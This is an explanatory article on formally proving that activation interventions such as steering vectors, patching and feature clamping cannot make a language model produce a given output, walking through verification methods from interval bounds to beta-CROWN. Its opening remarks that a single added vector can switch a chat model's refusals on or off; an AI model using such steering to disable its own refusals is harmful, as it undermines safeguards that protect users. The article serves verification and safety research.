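# Can we certify which behaviours an activation intervention cannot produce?

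## What would it mean to prove that an intervention cannot produce a behaviour?

An activation intervention is a deliberate change to the numbers inside a neural network while it runs. Researchers use these interventions both to study language models and to control them. For example, adding a single well-chosen vector to a chat model's internal state can switch its refusals on or off. Most research has focused on what interventions can do. A negative guarantee is instead a proof that no intervention from a stated set makes the model produce a stated output. The tools for such proofs come mostly from neural network verification, where researchers prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a region. That field developed around image classifiers and control systems.

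### From text to the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Current models are transformers, and most work on interventions relies on the description of them in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, while the feed-forward layers between them work on each position separately. Every layer reads from a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the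 network computes at a given layer and position, such as the residual stream at layer 40, position 7.

After the last layer the model converts the residual stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Under greedy decoding, the model outputs the token with the highest logit, while under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it appends the token to the text and runs again.

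### Three ways to intervene

The most common intervention adds a steering vector $v$, multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$, to the residual stream. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) defines it as an addition at every token position, so each position is steered directly and also attends to earlier positions that were steered. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a typical set-up, in which $v$ is the average activation on one group of test items minus the average on the others, scaled to length one. It adds $\alpha v$ at every position at layer 40 and decodes greedily, so any difference between two outputs comes from $\alpha$ alone.

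*Negative Before Positive* (2026) uses a second method, activation patching, which replaces activations outright. The experimenter runs the model on one input and, at a chosen layer, swaps in the activations from a run on another input. If the model then gives the other run's answer, that layer carries information that matters for that answer.

The third method clamps a value, holding it constant whatever the input. The value is often the strength of a feature, a direction in activation space found by a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extracted up to about 34 million features from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamps features linked to refusal at high values, which makes a model refuse unsafe prompts more often.

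A proof can treat all of these interventions as adding a vector to the activation. Replacing an activation $h$ with $h'$ adds $h' - h$. Clamping a feature from strength $f$ to $c$ adds $(c - f)$ times the feature's direction. The added vector may depend on the prompt, and *RealControlBench* (2026) also lets it vary with layer, position and everything generated so far, with one fixed vector as a special case. At any given moment, the intervention adds some vector $\delta$, so a proof has to specify which values of $\delta$ it allows.

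### The problem stated formally

Fix the model's weights, a prompt, a layer and a set of token positions. Let $h$ be the activations there, and let $g$ be the function that the remaining layers compute, from those activations to the logits for the next token. Choose a perturbation set $S$, which contains every change $\delta$ that the guarantee is to cover, and a set $U$ of forbidden outputs. A negative guarantee is a proof that

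$$g(h + \delta) \notin U \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S.$$

The reachable set is the set of all outputs $g(h+\delta)$ for $\delta$ in $S$, so the guarantee means that the reachable set and $U$ do not overlap.

Suppose the forbidden event is that greedy decoding outputs token $t$. Then $U$ contains every list of logits in which no other token scores higher than $t$. Staying out of $U$ requires that, for each $\delta$ in $S$, at least one token scores higher than $t$, though this token can differ between values of $\delta$. A simpler proof picks one preferred token and shows that its margin, its logit minus the logit of $t$, stays positive throughout $S$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary.

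This has the same form as the standard problem in neural network verification. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines that problem as showing that if an input lies in a set $\mathcal{X}$, then the output lies in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. Here $\mathcal{Y}$ is everything outside $U$. The only real difference is that the input is an activation halfway through the model, which changes nothing in principle. A network is a composition of layers (Bollig, 2026, *Verification of Neural Networks*), so it can be cut at any point, and the layers after the cut form a network whose input is $h + \delta$. Because of attention, the activations at untouched positions also feed into these later layers, but they are constants once the prompt is fixed.

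A ball around $h$ is a convenient choice of $S$, but most of its points may correspond to no text. Mishra and colleagues proved that, for a model with randomly drawn initial weights and ordinary training, almost surely no prompt produces the steered activation. They conclude that steering reveals little about what prompts can do. But the theorem only rules out exact equality of internal states, so a prompt could still produce the same words through a different state. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead let the replaced activations take exactly the values that a continuous region of real inputs produces.

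### Proof by drawing a frame

The reachable set of a sizeable network is too complicated to write down, so a prover computes an over-approximation. This is a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and may be larger.

Suppose the reachable set is an irregular ink blot on a sheet of paper, $U$ is a red square on the same sheet, and we draw a rectangular frame around the blot. If the frame doesn't overlap the square, this proves that the blot doesn't either, however much empty paper the frame encloses. If the frame does overlap the square, the overlap might contain ink or be blank, so we can't conclude anything. We can then draw a tighter frame, or cut the blot in two and frame each piece.

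The same thing in numbers: suppose that over all of $S$ the true margin of the preferred token over $t$ ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. A method that computes the limits 0.1 and 3.0 has proved that $t$ never wins. A looser method that computes −0.5 and 3.4 has proved nothing, even though the claim is just as true as before. (How a method arrives at such limits, layer by layer, is a subject of its own.)

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A method that draws one frame and stops is sound but incomplete, so it should answer only "proved" or "unknown". Liu and colleagues note that some tools report a property as violated when the frame touches the forbidden region $U$, even though the property may still hold. Refuting a guarantee requires an actual $\delta$ whose result lies in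 $U$.

Deciding robustness is NP-complete even for ReLU networks, whose only non-linear step is to replace negative values with zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a complete verifier therefore has to split the problem into cases, whose number can grow exponentially.

Soundness matters far more than completeness for a safety claim, and the field's annual competition scores tools accordingly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. When two tools disagreed, the one reporting a violation had to produce an input that the organisers could run. A claimed proof stood unless someone refuted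 it with such an input, so the reader of a certificate still has to trust the software that issued it.

### Why a failed search is not a proof

In a search, an experimenter tries one $\delta$ after another, usually with an optimiser to suggest the next, and checks whether the output lands in $U$. One success proves that the intervention can produce the behaviour, and anyone can confirm it by running the model. But even a thousand failures don't prove that it cannot, because an untried $\delta$ might still succeed.

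*What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies both lower and upper bounds on what a model can be made to output, using prompts rather than activations. The researchers searched for short prefixes that would force a chosen next token. With at most ten tokens, they could reach any given one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens at least 85% of the time. Those successes give a lower bound on the reachable set. In the remaining cases, up to 15%, the optimiser stopped without finding a prefix, which doesn't prove that the token is unreachable. The upper bound required a theorem, which covers a single attention head rather than a whole model.

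*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves that testing a small network on finitely many inputs cannot establish that an edit has removed a skill. Whatever inputs the tester picks, some network passes every check and keeps the skill in a gap between them. Three hidden neurons are enough to build such a network, because they can combine into a tent-shaped bump that rises inside the gap and is zero everywhere else. Choosing each input in light of earlier answers does not help, since the answers are the same with and without the bump. Uddin and colleagues built one such network, which passed checks on a grid of 40,401 inputs and 300 random ones. An exact solver then found an input where the skill remained, in a band 0.0006 wide. Ordinary training, with no deliberate attempt to hide the skill, produced three more cases among 160 small networks with four or five inputs.

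Their theorem covers inputs to a fixed edited network, whereas a negative guarantee has to cover interventions. The argument still carries over, because we can treat the part of the network after the intervened layer as a network of its own, with the intervened activations as its inputs. The argument applies only to deterministic testers who see nothing but outputs. A prover who reads the weights can bound how much the output changes between two test points, and so can rule out the bump.

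Random testing does give a statistical estimate. For those three networks, Uddin and colleagues drew two million random inputs and never hit the surviving region, which puts its share of the input space below 1.5 in a million with 95% confidence. That bound is correct, but the solver had already shown that the region exists. Whether such a small region matters depends on whether anyone is searching for inputs in it.

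A valid proof about a simpler model can also be mistaken for a proof of impossibility about the full model. The exact solver in that work could not represent softmax or layer normalisation (a rescaling step in standard transformers), so the exact transformer results are theorems about a small substitute built from threshold gates.

### What a certificate has to state

In the competition, a problem consists of a network, a condition on the inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. A certificate about activation interventions must specify more than this, and omitting any item can make it empty.

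- The model, meaning the exact weights and also the arithmetic. Proofs usually concern ideal real numbers, and computers round. Uddin and colleagues built a claim that their solver proved and the running program violated, by about $10^{-16}$. Proving the claim with some slack repairs this, but language models usually run at much lower precision than the 64-bit arithmetic of that experiment, so they would need more slack.
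- The prompts. A proof for one prompt says nothing about the next. Surrounding a prompt with a small ball of changes to its token vectors does not help much either: in the largest transformer that Uddin and colleagues certified, swapping a single token moved the input about 324 times as far as the ball's radius.
- The layer and the token positions. The same vector at every position is a far smaller perturbation set than an independent change at each.
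- The norm and the size of the change. With 4,096 dimensions, a box that lets every coordinate move by 0.1 contains changes of overall length 6.4, so "radius 0.1" could mean two very different promises. A radius also needs a yardstick. If activations typically have length 64, a change of length 1 is slight.
- The decoding rule, greedy or sampled, and at what temperature (a divisor applied to the logits before softmax).
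- The output property, as a set $U$ that a program can check. "Token $t$ has the highest logit" qualifies. "The reply is harmful" does not, and whether anything close to it could is a hard question in its own right.

By this standard, the steering experiment at layer 40 specifies most of a well-posed problem: the layer, the positions, the direction and the decoding rule. It still needs a range for $\alpha$. It also needs an explicit definition of the forbidden set, because a judging pipeline classifies its outputs.

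### What "cannot" means under sampling

The exponential function is never zero, so softmax gives every token in the vocabulary a positive probability, whatever the intervention does to the logits. Under plain sampling, any model can therefore output any token $t$. To say that a model "cannot" output $t$ must mean something weaker, either that $t$ is never the top token or that its probability stays below a stated bound.

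These come apart. A token that is never on top can still have a probability just under one half, if it runs a close second. What connects them is the margin. If some other token beats $t$ by at least $m$ throughout $S$, then at temperature 1

$$p_t \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

A margin of 10 keeps the probability of $t$ below about 0.00005, and a margin of about 13.8 keeps it below one in a million. But these bounds apply to a single draw. If the probability is exactly one in a million, a system that makes a million independent draws has about a 63% chance of producing the forbidden token at least once.

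## Which outputs are out of reach for any change to the final activations?

Just before the logits, a language model has only one step left, which is to multiply by the output matrix. This matrix has one row $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary, and the logit of token $i$ is

$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i,$$

where $x$ is the final activation, a vector with $d$ coordinates, and $b_i$ is a bias, a constant that many models leave out. Suppose an intervention can set $x$ to anything at all. Because the logits are linear in $x$, questions that are intractable for a deep network have exact answers here.

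### Tokens that can never come first

Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) showed in *Stolen Probability* that some tokens can be unreachable because of where their rows lie in space. The convex hull of a set of rows is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights. If there is no bias, a token whose row lies inside the convex hull of the other rows can never have the highest logit.

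Four tokens in two dimensions are enough to see why:

$$w_1=(1,0),\quad w_2=(-1,1),\quad w_3=(-1,-1),\quad w_4=(-0.2,0).$$

The first three rows form a triangle and the fourth lies inside it, since $w_4 = 0.4w_1+0.3w_2+0.3w_3$. Taking the dot product with any $x$ gives

$$z_4 = 0.4z_1+0.3z_2+0.3z_3.$$

Token 4's logit is always the average of the other three, so it can't exceed the largest of them. All four logits tie at $x=0$, and at every other $x$ some other token has a higher logit than token 4.

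Under sampling the token is still available. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials:

$$e^{z_4} \le 0.4e^{z_1}+0.3e^{z_2}+0.3e^{z_3} \le 0.4\,(e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}+e^{z_3}).$$

Dividing by the sum of all four exponentials shows that the probability of token 4 is at most $0.4/1.4$, or about 29%. The true maximum is 25.2%, at $x=(0.144, 0)$, so a token that greedy decoding never outputs could still appear in about a quarter of samples. Temperature does not change this bound, because dividing every logit by a number has the same effect as dividing $x$ by it. In general, the bound is $a/(1+a)$, where $a$ is the largest weight in the average. If a row were an even average of 1,000 others, its token's probability would stay below 0.1%.

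### Checking a real vocabulary

Demeter and colleagues looked for such tokens in small recurrent language models with widths $d$ of 50 to 200. The standard hull algorithm was too slow above ten dimensions, so they used an approximate one, which found 68% of the interior points in a ten-dimensional test. The effect weakened as the models got wider. In one family of models, the 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities on the training text had an average peak of 0.004% at width 50 and 0.113% at width 200.

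An exact test came from Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*. They call a token unargmaxable if no $x$ gives it the highest logit. Token $t$ comes first exactly when

$$(w_i-w_t)\cdot x + (b_i-b_t) < 0 \quad\text{for every } i \ne t.$$

Each inequality confines $x$ to one side of a flat boundary, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard solvers settle exactly. Grivas and colleagues use a version that also measures how much room the token has, by finding the largest ball that fits inside the region where it wins:

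$$\begin{aligned}\text{maximise } r \quad \text{subject to}\quad & (w_i-w_t)\cdot x + r\,\lVert w_i-w_t\rVert \le b_t-b_i \ \text{ for every } i\neq t,\\ & -100 \le x_k \le 100 \ \text{ for every coordinate } k,\quad r>0.\end{aligned}$$

If the solver finds a solution, $x$ is an activation that makes $t$ win, and if no solution exists, no activation in the box can make $t$ win. The method is therefore sound and complete in the verification sense.

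The box keeps every winning region bounded, because an unbounded region may have no largest ball inside it. Without a bias, only the direction of $x$ affects which token wins, but a bias makes its length matter too, so the size of the box can change whether a token is reachable. With a bias of 0.5, token 4 in the example wins at $x=0$, where the other logits are all zero, but only inside a small triangle around the origin whose furthest corner is 0.93 away.

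Solving the programme for every token would take too long, so Grivas and colleagues first run a fast search for an activation $x$ at which token $t$ scores highest. The search starts at $x=w_t$. If another token $i$ scores highest there, the search reflects $x$ across the boundary where $i$ and $t$ tie, which puts $t$ ahead of $i$, and then checks again. It repeats this up to 2,500 times. A failed search doesn't prove that no such $x$ exists, so they solve the exact programme for the tokens that remain. Surveying all 150 models took three days on one 12-core processor.

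Of those models, 13 had unargmaxable tokens. All 13 were translation models from one Helsinki NLP collection, with a width of 512 and a bias term. The other 130 translation models and the seven language models, which included BERT and GPT-2, had none. For the language models, the fast search needed fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. The unargmaxable tokens were rare and noisy, mostly single characters and garbled Unicode. Only two were word stems: "erecti", which came mainly from misspellings and rare words in clinical text, and most of the Russian word for "preliminary".

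Even these few results guarantee less about interventions than they appear to, because the exact check only covers activations inside the box. In the Arabic–English model, the check ruled out 184 tokens, although the fast search failed on only 40. The search presumably found winning activations for the other 144 or more, but outside the box. To justify the box, Grivas and colleagues ran 10 million sentence pairs through each of two models and found no coordinate larger than 95.4 in size. This is good evidence that the box covers ordinary translation, but an intervention can push a coordinate past the box's limit of 100.

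Later checks have found no more unargmaxable words. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more transformer language models and finding none. Outsiders could in principle test a closed model too, since *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to identify such tokens from the model's outputs alone. No one appears to have published an exact check of a language model released in 2025 or 2026.

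There is little reason to expect many such tokens in those models. Rows of equal length can never lie inside one another's hull, and *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) uses this fact for the vectors that attention selects among. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that, with suitable weights, even two dimensions are enough for any token in any vocabulary to come first. Spacing the rows evenly around a circle achieves this, for example. The proof doesn't establish which weights training produces. Basri and Jacobs (2026) go further in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, showing that even a random output matrix can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large set of top tokens. Their experiments on trained matrices support the same conclusion.

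### How far is the nearest change of top token?

For a token that can win, the useful question is how large a change to $x$ it needs. Let token $i$ be on top, with margin $m = z_i - z_t$ over a rival $t$. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the margin by $(w_i-w_t)\cdot\delta$. A dot product is never larger in size than the product of the two lengths, so the margin falls by at most $\lVert w_i-w_t\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$, and it falls by exactly that much when $\delta$ points along $w_t-w_i$. The shortest change that brings $t$ level with $i$ therefore has length

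$$\frac{m}{\lVert w_i-w_t\rVert}.$$

The exact certified radius is the smallest of these values over all rival tokens. No shorter change can alter the top token, and any larger radius would include a change that does.

Take the four tokens again, without biases, at $x=(2,1)$. Token 1 is on top with a logit of 2.

| Rival | Logit | Margin of token 1 | Length of weight difference | Distance to a tie |
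|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2 | −1 | 3 | 2.24 | 1.34 |
| Token 3 | −3 | 5 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Token 4 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.00 |

Token 2 determines the certified radius of 1.34, although token 4 has the second-highest logit. When two tokens' rows are close together, a change to $x$ of a given length shifts the margin between them only slightly, so even a small margin can require a large change to close. Tying with token 1 is also not enough to make token 4 the top output, because the shortest change that ties them leads to $x=(0,1)$, where token 2 has a higher logit than both.

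For a real model, this calculation takes one pass over the vocabulary. The formula above uses Euclidean length. If the perturbation set is instead a box, where each coordinate can move by up to the same amount, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $w_i-w_t$, and the radius in the example drops to 1.

### The limit that normalisation sets

So far $x$ could be anything, but in most current models it can't, unless the intervention comes after the final normalisation. A common choice is RMS normalisation, which divides the residual stream $u$ by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale:

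$$x = \gamma \odot n, \qquad n = \frac{u}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_k u_k^2}}.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the vector $n$ always has length $\sqrt d$. With $\varepsilon$ it is slightly shorter. If the output layer has no bias, the difference between two logits is

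$$z_t - z_i = \big(\gamma\odot(w_t-w_i)\big)\cdot n \;\le\; \sqrt d\;\lVert\gamma\odot(w_t-w_i)\rVert.$$

This limit holds for every prompt and every intervention applied before the final normalisation, regardless of the intervention's layer or size.

Since $n$ lies on a sphere and the remaining steps are linear, the logits must lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, tested this on Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss. They could tell which model had produced an output by checking which ellipse it lay on, and the output was several orders of magnitude closer to the right model's ellipse than to the others.

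An intervention that cancels nearly all of the residual stream can move the logits inside the ellipse, because $\varepsilon$ then dominates the denominator and $n$ shrinks towards zero. In the four-token example with the added bias, ordinary activations would have length $\sqrt2$ after normalisation (taking $\gamma$ as 1) and could never enter the small triangle where token 4 wins, but an intervention that almost erased the stream could. The limit on logit differences still holds, because it only requires $n$ to be no longer than $\sqrt d$.

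Suppose a model has a width of 4,096 and the scaled weight difference between tokens $t$ and $i$ has length 0.5. The limit is then $\sqrt{4096} \times 0.5 = 32$, which allows $t$ to be $e^{32}$, or about 80 trillion, times as likely as $i$. If the same limit applied between $t$ and every other token in a vocabulary of 100,000, it would rule out only probabilities for $t$ within about a billionth of 1. Keeping $t$ below 50% would require a limit of about 11.5, and so scaled differences no longer than about 0.18.

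The limit is more useful for measuring how large an intervention must be. The shortest change to the residual stream that ties $i$ and $t$, as a fraction of the stream's length, is the current margin divided by the limit. This follows from the distance formula, because dividing $u$ by a positive number never changes which logit is higher. With a margin of 6 and a limit of 32, an intervention at the last layer must be at least about 19% as long as the residual stream to tie them.

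### What is left to exclude

Nearly every exact list of logits is unreachable. In a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the logits can fill only a 4,096-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space. Most complete rankings of the tokens are also impossible. With ten tokens, two dimensions and no bias, only 90 of the 3,628,800 orders can occur (Grivas et al.).

Some ties are impossible too. If four rows are at the corners of a square, two opposite corners can never share first place by themselves, because whenever their logits are equal and $x$ is not zero, one of the other two is higher. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) gives the general condition. Every set of $k$ tokens can tie for first place only if the rows are the corners of a shape in which any $k$ corners form a face. So a model may be unable to give two particular continuations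 the same top probability, even though it can rank either one first.

None of this corresponds to a behaviour that anyone would want to forbid. Even when a token is unargmaxable, the model can usually spell the same string with shorter tokens. A developer who wants to ban a token can simply remove it from the list of candidates before decoding.

Moving the intervention to an earlier layer doesn't make any more outputs unconditionally impossible. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that layers of the usual design, which normalise their input and add their result back to the residual stream, can produce any output vector, given the right input vector. An intervention that can set the activations at every position to any value can therefore produce any final residual stream. To exclude more than the output matrix already does, a guarantee has to limit what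 the intervention may change.

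## How is a bound carried from an intermediate layer to the output?

When an intervention acts several layers before the output, a verifier has to carry bounds on the change through every layer in between. Matrix multiplications are easy to handle exactly. The hard parts are handling the non-linear steps and preserving enough of the relations between different values.

A network with two ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods. Let the intervened activation be $h=(1,0)$, and let the intervention change each coordinate by up to $r$, so that $S$ is a box. The remaining layers compute

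$$y_1=h_1+h_2,\qquad y_2=h_1-h_2,\qquad m=\mathrm{ReLU}(y_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y_2)-0.5,$$

where $m$ is the margin of the preferred token over a forbidden one. Without an intervention, the margin is 1.5. The guarantee holds if $m$ stays positive throughout the box.

This network is small enough to analyse by hand. $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ is never less than $y$, so $m$ is at least $y_1+y_2-0.5$, which equals $2h_1-0.5$. Since $h_1$ is at least $1-r$, the margin is at least $1.5-2r$, and for $r$ up to 1 the activation $(1-r,0)$ attains that value. The guarantee is therefore true for every $r$ below 0.75 and false above it. At $r=0.8$, the activation $(0.2,0)$ has a margin of −0.1. A general-purpose method has to establish this without the shortcut used here.

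### Carrying a range for every value

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method. It stores a lower and an upper limit for each value and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write the limits as a centre $\mu$ and a half-width $\rho$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ turns these into

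$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad \rho'=|W|\,\rho,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every minus sign removed. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the method just applies it to both ends of the range.

At $r=0.5$, $h_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and $h_2$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Both $y_1$ and $y_2$ then have centre 1 and half-width 1, so each ranges from 0 to 2, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding the two ranges and subtracting 0.5 gives limits of −0.5 and 3.5 for the margin. Because the lower limit is negative, this bound doesn't prove that the margin stays positive, although its true minimum is 0.5.

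The margin cannot reach −0.5, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ would both have to be 0, and $y_1=0$ requires $h_2=-0.5$ while $y_2=0$ requires $h_2=+0.5$. The intervals do not preserve the fact that both values depend on the same $h$. Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who illustrate this loss with the same matrix, point out that it compounds with depth. When they replaced some of a tighter method's intermediate bounds with intervals, the final bounds moved by up to 6 in a four-layer network and by up to 792 in a six-layer network.

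The advantage of intervals is that they need only about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. Gowal and colleagues showed that if training penalises bad interval bounds, the weights adapt until the bounds are fairly tight. That doesn't help certify a language model that has already been trained.

One of their refinements is to bound the margin between two logits directly instead of bounding each logit separately. This applies to any model and needs no extra computation. Suppose the logits are $3a$ and $2a$, with $a$ between 1 and 2. Bounding them separately gives at least 3 for the first and at most 4 for the second, which guarantees only that the margin is at least −1. Subtracting the two rows of the output matrix first gives a margin of $a$, which is at least 1. Every method below makes the margin the network's output in this way.

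### Carrying a line

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which carries a linear formula backwards from the output. At $r=0.5$ neither $y_1$ nor $y_2$ can be negative, so both ReLUs pass their inputs on unchanged and

$$m=y_1+y_2-0.5=2h_1-0.5.$$

The two $h_2$ terms cancel. Since $h_1$ is at least 0.5, the margin is at least 0.5, and the guarantee is proved.

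At $r=0.6$, each $y$ ranges from −0.2 to 2.2. Either unit may now switch off, though the two can't be off together, and the formula above no longer holds everywhere. Researchers call a unit unstable when its input range $[l,u]$ includes both signs. Its output $a=\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$ always satisfies

$$a\ge 0,\qquad a\ge y,\qquad a\le \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

These inequalities, known as the triangle relaxation, enclose a triangle which is the smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU. CROWN keeps the upper side but replaces the two lower sides with the single bound $a\ge s\,y$, where the slope $s$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

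The backward pass for a lower limit then runs as follows.

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden units.
2. Replace each unstable unit by its lower line if its weight is positive and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the formula for the linear layer beneath, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's units.
4. Repeat until only the intervened activation is left, in the form $m\ge c\cdot h'+k$, where $h'$ is the changed activation.
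5. Take the minimum of that expression over $S$.

The last step is the same calculation that gives the exact radius at the output matrix. Over a Euclidean ball of radius $r$ around $h$, the minimum of $c\cdot x+k$ is $c\cdot h+k-r\lVert c\rVert$. For a box, the sum of the absolute values of $c$'s entries again replaces $\lVert c\rVert$. Because $c$ now summarises several layers, the result is only a lower limit.

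In the example, using slope $s$ for both units gives

$$m\ \ge\ s\,(y_1+y_2)-0.5\ =\ 2s\,h_1-0.5\ \ge\ 0.8s-0.5.$$

Slope 1 gives a lower bound of 0.3 on the margin, which is the true minimum and proves that the margin stays positive. Slope 0 gives −0.5, which is too low to prove this. Bounding both units by their upper line, $a\le 0.917\,(y+0.2)$, shows that the margin is at most 2.8.

The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so the verifier computes those first. Starting with the earliest layer, it treats each hidden unit as the output and runs the backward pass from there. The lines also depend on $r$, so the certified radius has no direct formula. Zhang and colleagues find it by bisection, increasing $r$ when a proof succeeds and decreasing it when one fails.

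Nothing in the procedure is special to ReLU. Any function will do if two lines can enclose it over a range, and CROWN uses tangents and chords for smooth curves such as the sigmoid. (Attention and softmax need more work, because they multiply and divide values that all vary at once.)

Keeping the shared dependence matters particularly in a transformer, because every layer adds its result to the residual stream it read. For example, if a layer cancels half of its input, $h$ becomes $h-0.5h$. When $h$ can vary by $r$ either way, the result can vary by $0.5r$. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives $1.5r$, which is three times too large, and the next layer's bound is computed from this wider range.

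### Choosing the slopes

Any slope between 0 and 1 for the lower line gives a valid limit, so the choice only affects how tight the limit is. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, uses the same slope as the upper line, which is 0.917 in the example and gives a lower limit of 0.23. CROWN uses slope 1 if $u$ is at least as large as $|l|$ and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU curve.

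That rule gives the best bound at $r=0.6$, but it sets each unit's slope separately. At $r=1.2$ each $y$ ranges from −1.4 to 3.4, so the rule still gives slope 1. Since $h_1$ can now fall to −0.2, slope 1 gives the sum of the two ReLUs a lower bound of −0.4, even though ReLUs are never negative. Slope 0 gives the correct bound of 0. If the constant in the margin were $+0.3$ instead of $-0.5$, slope 0 would prove the guarantee but the rule's slope 1 would not.

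*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore optimises the slopes. Its method, now called α-CROWN, calculates how a small change in each slope would affect the final limit, then adjusts all the slopes in the direction that improves it. (Here α denotes a slope, not the coefficient of a steering vector.) This is the same kind of gradient step used to train networks, so it runs well on the same hardware. The limit is valid wherever the optimiser stops, so the optimiser doesn't have to find the best slopes.

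The two units' slopes have to be chosen together. At $r=0.6$, using slope 1 for one unit and slope 0 for the other gives a limit of −0.7, which is worse than the limit from slope 0 for both, because the $h_2$ terms no longer cancel.

Before α-CROWN, people usually got a tight bound by giving all the triangles to a linear programming solver. With $l$ and $u$ fixed, the best slopes give the same bound as the solver. α-CROWN can sometimes find a tighter bound because it can also optimise the slopes used to compute $l$ and $u$, which shrinks the triangles.

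### Splitting into cases

The true maximum is 2.7, but no choice of slope lowers the upper limit of 2.8, because the gap comes from the triangle's upper side. At $h=(1.6,0)$, both $y$ values are 1.6, but the upper side allows each ReLU to output 1.65.

Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting on the sign of an unstable unit's input. Once the sign is fixed, the unit is either the identity or zero, and its triangle disappears. Splitting on both units in the example gives four cases:

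| First unit | Second unit | Margin | True range at $r=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | $2h_1-0.5$ | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| On | Off | $h_1+h_2-0.5$ | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Off | On | $h_1-h_2-0.5$ | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Off | Off | $-0.5$ | Impossible |

Taken together, these cases give the exact range, 0.3 to 2.7.

But plain CROWN doesn't recover all of this table, because it takes the minimum over the whole box and ignores the condition that defines each case. In the second row it finds a lower limit of −0.7, at a point where the second unit is actually on. In the last row it gives −0.5 for a case that never occurs, and no units are left to split. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound with such limits is incomplete for this reason, and they used a linear programming solver to rule out impossible cases.

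Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, removed the need for that solver by building the condition into the formula. In the second row, the condition is $y_2<0$. Adding $\beta y_2$ to the margin, for any $\beta\ge0$, can therefore only lower it:

$$m\ \ge\ h_1+h_2-0.5+\beta\,(h_1-h_2).$$

With $\beta=0$ the limit is −0.7, as before. Setting $\beta=1$ cancels the $h_2$ terms and raises the limit to 0.3, which is exact. In the last row, where both $y$ values are negative, adding $\beta(y_1+y_2)$ gives a lower limit of $0.8\beta-0.5$. This limit increases indefinitely with $\beta$, so the case must contain no activations. Gradient steps tune each $\beta$ alongside the slopes, and Wang and colleagues prove that branch and bound with these limits is sound and complete.

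In practice, a verifier splits one unit at a time rather than listing every case. It computes a lower bound on the margin for each half, drops any half whose bound is positive, and splits the rest again. At $r=0.6$ it would need no splits, because slope 1 is enough to prove the guarantee. If time runs out, the lowest bound among the remaining pieces is still a valid lower bound on the margin.

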